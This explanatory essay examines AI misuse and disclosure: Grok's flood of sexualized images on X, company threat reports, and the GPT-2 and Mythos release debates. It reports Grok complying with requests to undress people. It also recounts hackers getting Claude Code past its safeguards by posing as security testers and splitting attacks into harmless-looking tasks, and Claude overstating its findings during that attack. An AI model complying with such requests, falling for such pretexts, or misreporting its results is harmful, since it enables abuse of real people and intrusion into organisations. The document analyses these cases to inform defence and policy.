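Journalists reported in May 2025 that Grok would edit photographs to remove women's clothes, and such requests multiplied through December. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. The chatbot wrote the apology, so it doesn't show that anyone at xAI had noticed the problem.

On 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled both xAI and X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

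Grok's public replies made the abuse worse because the images could easily spread (Fortune, 2026) and other users could see from each successful reply that the request worked.

### What outsiders counted

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes how the group collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. The group used Google's Gemini model to classify each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether the person wore little clothing. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of these showed women.

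About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes, so it overstates how many images sexualized minors. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample.

The best-known estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to about 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. CCDH classed 12,995 images as sexualized, and 101 of those probably showed children. It scaled these numbers up to the roughly 4.62 million images Grok had posted:

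estimated total = (images found ÷ images sampled) × images posted

For children, the estimate is (101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million, or about 23,300, so each of the 101 images represents about 231 on X. Even if CCDH judged every age correctly, random sampling gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images of any kind, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. The figure depends far more on CCDH's definition, which included people in underwear or swimwear, in sexual positions, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether these people had consented. The estimate is therefore not a count of victims, and Musk's bikini picture would probably have met the definition.

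The *New York Times* looked only for sexualized images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated the total at 1.8 million. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's account for 24 hours.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
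|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Grok's posts that day | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to about 8 January | 20,000 | About 3 million sexualized images (65%), including about 23,300 of children |

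All four counts cover only what Grok's account posted on X. On Grok's own website and app, people could privately make images that were far more explicit. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It alerted the French authorities to material that seemed to show minors. Nobody outside the company could estimate how much more there was.

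Researchers faced obstacles in counting these images on X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on them by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk had also sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data for an earlier study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

### The restrictions and what they achieved

| Date in 2026 | Change | What people could still do |
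|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying users | Pay, use X's separate editing button, or use Grok's website or app |
| 14–15 January | X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Use the website or app |
| By 19 March | xAI limited image generation on the website and app to paying users | Pay |

X also blocked newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

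Sexualized images on X became much rarer within two weeks. The *New York Times* found that the first restriction greatly reduced the number of images Grok posted. AI Forensics found that the share of them showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Charging for images would reduce their number but would not obviously change what the remaining users asked for, so X had probably tightened its filters before it announced the second restriction.

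Later evidence is less complete. AI Forensics reported that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualized images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

In June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). WIRED's finding does not show when the images were made. But Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November, which suggests the safeguards were still unreliable. None of these later checks gives a rate to compare with January's.

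### Investigations, bans and lawsuits

| Authority | Action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French prosecutors | Opened an investigation on 2 January and searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk did not attend an April hearing; prosecutors said they would continue |
| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok, then opened an investigation | Undecided on 3 December |
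| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in mid-January | Restored access by 1 February |
| Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | No provisional finding by 14 October |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok | Found in June that it had broken privacy law |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies on 23 November | Unresolved |

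Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, shows that it was still gathering evidence nine months after opening the case. By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case concerns X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

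Some newer laws target the tools directly. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make sexualized images without consent, with fines of $500,000. In September, xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act.

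In a proposed class action in California, women have also sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. A separate proposed class action alleges that xAI reused abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Neither case has established liability.

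Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law. Both accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful. The maximum penalty per wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend heavily on how the courts count violations.

### The company's account

*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the response to the two states from the former xAI companies, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. A spokesperson said the people responsible had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The spokesperson also said the company had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections and kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics. *xAI sues Grok user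 for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children.

The evidence from January does not fit this account well. Fortune found that the prompt "put her in a transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January, and AI Forensics concluded that users had not needed to get around any safeguard. The company's account may be more accurate for later months, when there were stronger filters to get around. It is also doubtful that the company acted promptly. X introduced its first restriction eight days after Musk's post, and Grok posted most of the 4.4 million images in that time.

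On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. The public counts were mostly of images showing swimwear and underwear, so they do not contradict his statement. The material AI Forensics sent to the French authorities is harder to reconcile with it, although the group only suspected that the material showed minors.

### What changed the product

CCDH and the *New York Times* published the two best-known estimates on 22 January, a week after the second January restriction, so those estimates can't have prompted either restriction. AI Forensics and Bloomberg published theirs before the first restriction, so those may have contributed. By then, however, X also faced worldwide press coverage, a French investigation and questions from Ofcom. Before or around the time of the second restriction, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened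 investigations. So much pressure arrived in two weeks that nobody can say how much any one part of it mattered.

Some details suggest that the law mattered. X blocked one type of image only where it was illegal, and Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after the companies made or promised changes. X also had restrictions before Grok's website and app did, and AI Forensics considered the website and app outside the Digital Services Act. But the images on X were also public, so embarrassment could explain why restrictions came there first. On 7 January, WIRED reported on the more explicit images from the website, and people could still make sexual images there two weeks later.

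Ofcom's investigation led to one fix, which was unrelated to Grok's image editor. Ofcom found that some accounts could, in certain circumstances, view pornography on X without proof of age. X changed its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the problem.

### Whether better documents would have helped

Journalists had described the abuse seven months before it surged, and xAI advertised its spicy mode. A more general warning in X's risk report would therefore have added little to what was already public. It also would not have deterred the people making the images, who could see that Grok complied.

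Publishing a test result before launch might have done more. xAI could have asked the editor to undress people in a few hundred photographs and reported how often it refused. Regulators and journalists could then have challenged a poor result before millions of people had the tool, and the company would have had to decide whether to launch with that result on record. If xAI had also published staffing figures, outsiders could have questioned those too. Vergnolle cites reported internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

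Someone would still have had to act on the information. The Commission had X's risk reports, and almost a year after the abuse it has yet to decide whether X broke the law. An honest report in the autumn of 2025 might not have led to an order by December.

The companies' public statements may matter more in court, because Virginia and Oregon have to show that people were misled. If the states win, companies will have a stronger reason not to exaggerate their safeguards. They could also promise less, which would leave outsiders with fewer claims to check.

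## Companies' reports of misuse on their own services

Conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private, unlike Grok's posts on X, so when someone uses one of these services for a scam or a hack, the company that runs it may be the only one that can notice. In early 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports about the abuse it catches, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. These threat reports are meant mainly to help others defend against malicious use.

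### How companies find and report abuse

A case often begins with an automatic alert. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for hacking, along with YARA rules, a standard way for security teams to describe patterns from earlier attacks. When an alert is serious, investigators look for other accounts that the same people control. The company then bans the accounts and may warn the victims and inform the authorities.

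A company may also share "indicators of compromise", the technical traces an attacker leaves, such as the address of a server. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to find out whether the attacker has reached them too.

The public reports describe selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, covers romance fraud, other scams and covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind a political campaign.

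Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from Google's chatbot, Gemini, and from Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. It can therefore include attacks that did not involve Gemini. In May 2026, Google reported finding an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the first such attack it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented that.

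### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic did not name the roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

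The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, which hindered the hackers.

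Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave more detail under oath at a congressional hearing that December. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. As evidence that the hackers were Chinese, Graham cited their choice of targets and their working hours, which included breaks for lunch and national holidays in China.

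Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. In its public summary, the company first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake was large, but readers had no activity logs to check the claim against.

### What security researchers said was missing

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such evidence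 so that others can look for the same attack. The Stack quotes another specialist, who wanted to know which tools the hackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know more about how well the AI had worked. Anthropic acknowledged Claude's errors in its report but did not state how often they happened or which tasks ordinary hacking software could have done just as well. That information would help defenders judge the threat and be of little use to an attacker.

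Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. It did not want to make them public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing may have done more to stop the hackers than publication would have, because other AI companies could look for them on their own services. But an organisation without a sharing agreement could not check its systems for them unless Anthropic contacted it. Anthropic could also have published indicators, as the security firm Volexity had done that October in a report on hackers who had suspected links to China and seemed to be using AI.

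Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open models. His accusation doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the attack, but the company did have something to gain from making AI look powerful, because its report advised security teams to try AI for defence, which Anthropic sells.

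Disclosing the case also exposed Anthropic to questions from Congress that it would have avoided by keeping quiet. According to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, members asked why the company had needed two weeks to identify the attackers. Representative Seth Magaziner thought a request to look for weaknesses in a computer system should set off an immediate alert.

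### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators for several of them. In one case, a business ran a network of fake dating apps with about three AI characters for every real person, and Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for the characters in two weeks. Anthropic listed the operation's web domains and some of its apps so that anyone could check them, and privately told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews.

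But published indicators may be losing some of their value. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware whenever they did. If other attackers do the same, an indicator published months later may no longer match anything. Fast private warnings would then become more useful to defenders.

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe several influence operations. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group had generated social media comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the wider debate legitimate, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome, which could affect which campaigns it chooses to expose.

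When a company names an organisation in a misuse report, journalists can check that organisation's claims. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers denied the affiliation the think tank had claimed.

In October, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that ran its own research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local staff apparently did not know who was behind it. OpenAI's report may therefore have warned them as well as the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.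 This let OpenAI describe much of the operation even though it had seen them make little campaign material with its models.

### Bans and repeat offenders

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 |
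| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the last from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but harmful use may not have risen as much, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country it does not serve. It gives no breakdown by reason. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), an earlier version of the same page, mentioned only violations of the usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of violation.

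One group can also control many accounts, so the number of accounts doesn't measure the number of people involved. Anthropic's September report describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese AI company Moonshot used to reach Claude. The share of successful appeals against bans rose from about 3% in late 2025 to about 11% in early 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become more generous in reviewing appeals.

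Some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video generators. When OpenAI acted against scammers in Cambodia in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the users quickly moved to a second pool.

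These examples do not show how common repeat offending is, and Anthropic's ban totals don't show how many of the accounts belonged to people it had banned before. Bans are also less effective against attackers who steal access from someone else. An activist hacker who targeted European political parties in spring 2026 used only stolen access keys for a month, so the activity looked like that of legitimate customers.

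### Why the reports cannot show a trend

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found. If its next report contains twice as many cases, the cause could be more abuse, more investigators or a decision to publish a longer report.

Ban totals cover more than a few chosen cases, but they depend on how much abuse a company detects. If a company bans only real abusers, and every one it detects, then:

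bans = abusive accounts × share detected

Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts in one year and 6,000 in the next. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Scenario | Abusive accounts | Share detected | Bans | Abusive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Second year, if abuse tripled | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Second year, if only detection improved | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
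| Second year, if abuse fell and detection improved | 7,500 | 80% | 6,000 | 1,500 |

The public would see 6,000 bans in each version of the second year, although anywhere from 1,500 to 24,000 abusers could have escaped. The company could narrow that range by having testers imitate abuse from ordinary accounts and publishing the share of testers it caught. Real criminals might be harder to catch, but readers would still learn whether detection had improved.

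Different companies' figures cannot usefully be added together, because companies have no common definition of misuse. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to attempts at distillation, which means training another model on ChatGPT's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic also counts unauthorised distillation as misuse, while Google (2026) describes similar copying as a type of corporate espionage. Copying a model hurts its developer and may produce a version with weaker safeguards, but a total that combined it with fraud would be of little use for measuring either.

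A company also loses sight of people who move to another model. Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report that it could see only how people used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Anthropic observed one such move. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards made the copying less effective. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Someone who saw only the figures for Fable would have thought the copying had stopped. If the staff had switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would probably not have known where they went.

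### A proposal for standard reports

Social media companies have published regular figures on abuse for years. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok report violations of their rules and government requests for user data. Social media companies also often have established ways to tell users about account restrictions and handle appeals.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed that AI developers adopt a similar practice by regularly publishing essential information about their models in a structured report. The proposal builds on developers' voluntary commitments to the G7 and the White House to publish transparency reports. The 2024 index described the company reports collected for it as "rudimentary forms" of such documents.

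A fixed structure would make it harder for a company to drop an awkward figure unnoticed. Companies already earn credit in the index for disclosing how often they enforce their usage policies. But to interpret a change in the number of bans, readers would also need the number of active accounts, the reasons for the bans and the methods of detection. They would also need every company to use the same definitions and explain any change in how it counts.

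Anthropic publishes some detail on how it detects the child sexual abuse material it reports. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. If the total rises after Anthropic improves the classifier, readers will be able to see which source of reports grew.

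Other kinds of disclosure would not fill the gap. Some laws now require incident reports, but these cover individual serious cases. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish reports of unexpected model behaviour, but not of what people use its models for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires regular figures on enforcement and complaints, but on Claude's website it covers only certain features. Even a required report can leave out the main problem, as when X's annual risk reports omitted Grok.

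## GPT-2 and the open release of models

A company can catch and report abuse of a model that runs on its own computers. If it lets people download the model instead, it can't see what they do with it, ban them or repair the model's safeguards. But outsiders can study a downloaded model much more closely, so people have long disagreed about whether open release reduces misuse or adds to it. OpenAI started the best-known early argument in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

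### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. It was weak by today's standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it sometimes described fires burning under water, and it produced reasonable text in only about half of its attempts, even on familiar topics.

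OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

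In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 and studying the effects of each. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
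| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Selected partners received the larger versions early. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change this plan.

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, and OpenAI considered the difference small enough to favour releasing the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could use the model, but did not show that any had done so.

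OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it not accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews, of which GPT-2 wrote 100, and the detector is right 95% of the time for both fake and genuine reviews. It would catch 95 of the fake reviews but also flag 495 genuine ones.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only weak evidence that the model was harmless, because people ran it on their own computers and OpenAI could learn about misuse only if someone mentioned it or noticed the results. The company also could not tell whether the delay had prevented any harm, because it had no similar model released without a delay to compare with GPT-2.

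### The dispute over withholding it

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, opposed OpenAI's decision in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and the public became more sceptical.

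Zhang also thought GPT-2's text was too incoherent to be dangerous, and he worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise if the developer committed to a release date, but OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

His argument works best when a fake does harm by fooling people. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, as happened to many of the women in Grok's pictures. Constantly doubting what one reads is also a burden, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, especially if people start to distrust true information.

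Other critics tried to show that withholding the model was futile. Two computer science master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to demonstrate how easily a malicious group could build one. Most spammers are probably less capable than these students, so OpenAI's delay may have hindered some of them, but after the students published their copy, nobody needed the skill to build one.

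A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat. The team published the code and, for a time, gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it. Grover was useful for detecting fake articles, but when the team discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of those articles.

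Some people who wanted the model released were less certain. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, argued for release because that side had received little careful attention, but did not claim to settle the question. With hindsight, OpenAI could probably have released GPT-2 sooner without much harm, though it had less evidence in February 2019. The delay left other researchers without full access for nine months.

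### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model from the public because it feared the model would be misused for hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, many of which maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

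Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In a separate search of open-source projects, security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

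The delay was also meant to give software makers time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, but it was too short for them to repair most of them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. Many of these developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model similar in ability to Mythos, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic said it had improved the safeguards enough for general release and had deliberately made them cautious.

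| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Hacking |
| Evidence of danger | Samples of convincing text | Thousands of real software flaws |
| Early access | Research partners | About 50 organisations, for defence |
| Next step | Larger versions for anyone to download | A similar model with safeguards, on services the company controls |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes |

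Anthropic kept control of Fable 5, so it could release the model, watch how people used it and tighten the safeguards later. OpenAI had to judge the risk of GPT-2 before it published anything, because it could not reverse any stage of the release.

### The argument from computer security

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security, where experts have argued about secrecy for much longer. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy steals the whole system, as long as the key, which the users can change, stays secret. This is now called Kerckhoffs' principle, and security specialists call the opposite approach "security by obscurity".

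Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works must first find out. They object to secrecy as the main protection, since a hidden flaw still exists and someone may find it. Secrecy can also make designers overconfident and prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes. But openness improves security only if people examine the system and the developer fixes what they find.

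Security researchers usually delay publishing a flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, they first tell the software's maker privately, then publish after allowing time for a repair. Anthropic follows a common convention for the flaws its models find. It publishes them after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

Ashish Arora and colleagues measured how disclosing software flaws affects both defenders and attackers. In a 2010 paper on patches, they found that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The threat of disclosure therefore gives slow companies a reason to release patches.

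Their 2006 paper on attacks used data from honeypots, which are computers set up to attract hackers. On average, public flaws with a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. But after allowing for the passage of time, the researchers found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Patching a secret flaw caused a burst of attacks, which then declined. Attackers had probably learned of the flaw from the patch, and could still use it against anyone who had not installed it.

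These results support disclosing a flaw when the maker can fix it quickly and most users will install the fix. That is realistic for a jailbreak of a model on its developer's servers, but not for a flaw in a model that people have downloaded.

### Harms that a patch cannot fix

Shevlane and Dafoe use door locks to show how the argument can fail outside software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had done roughly what people in his own field expected.

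Much AI misuse, such as voice cloning, is more like the locks than like software. Hall and colleagues still see a useful comparison with encrypted messaging and the anonymous browsing tool Tor. Criminals use both, but security researchers overwhelmingly support them because they also protect journalists, dissidents and victims of abuse. That defence is less persuasive for a model trained specifically to make fake nude images of a particular woman, because it has no comparable protective use.

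Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that different parts of a release help different people. A research paper helps experts who could build the system themselves once they had the idea. Code helps people with less skill. A trained model helps people who could not afford to train one, so publishing it makes misuse possible for many who would have gained nothing from the paper.

Kerckhoffs' principle does not support releasing the model either. A code that follows the principle remains safe after theft because the enemy still lacks the key, but an open-weight model has no key. Anyone who downloads it can retrain it until it stops refusing, or delete the separate filter that checks its output. The principle is more useful for judging a model that stays on the developer's servers, whose safeguards should hold even against attackers who know how they work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed this standard when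 Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with inside information.

### Marginal risk

Even if an open model helps an attacker, its release may add little harm if the attacker already has something just as good. In the 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

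They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of that harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

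A study showing that an open model can explain how to obtain a dangerous virus does not establish marginal risk, the risk added by the model, until someone checks what the same person could learn from a search engine or a model that was already available. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of it lacked the analysis needed to show how much risk open models added.

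OpenAI had reasoned in a similar way in 2019, when it compared the credibility of text from the full version of GPT-2 with text from a version half the size. The full version scored only 0.19 points higher, but the previous step, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, had added 0.65. A developer who compares each release only with the last can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

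The same problem arises when every developer justifies its release by pointing to the others. Shevlane and Dafoe had already argued in 2020 that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a risky publication because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release changes, but it is less suited to setting a rule for all developers, because each can truthfully say that its own model adds little while the total harm keeps growing.

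A marginal-risk estimate also depends on when someone makes it. A hacking model that would have added a lot of risk in April 2026 will add less once several similar models are available, or if software makers have fixed the flaws in their products by then.

### Abusive images from downloadable models

The evidence that open models add to harm is strongest for sexual images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, examined one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them.

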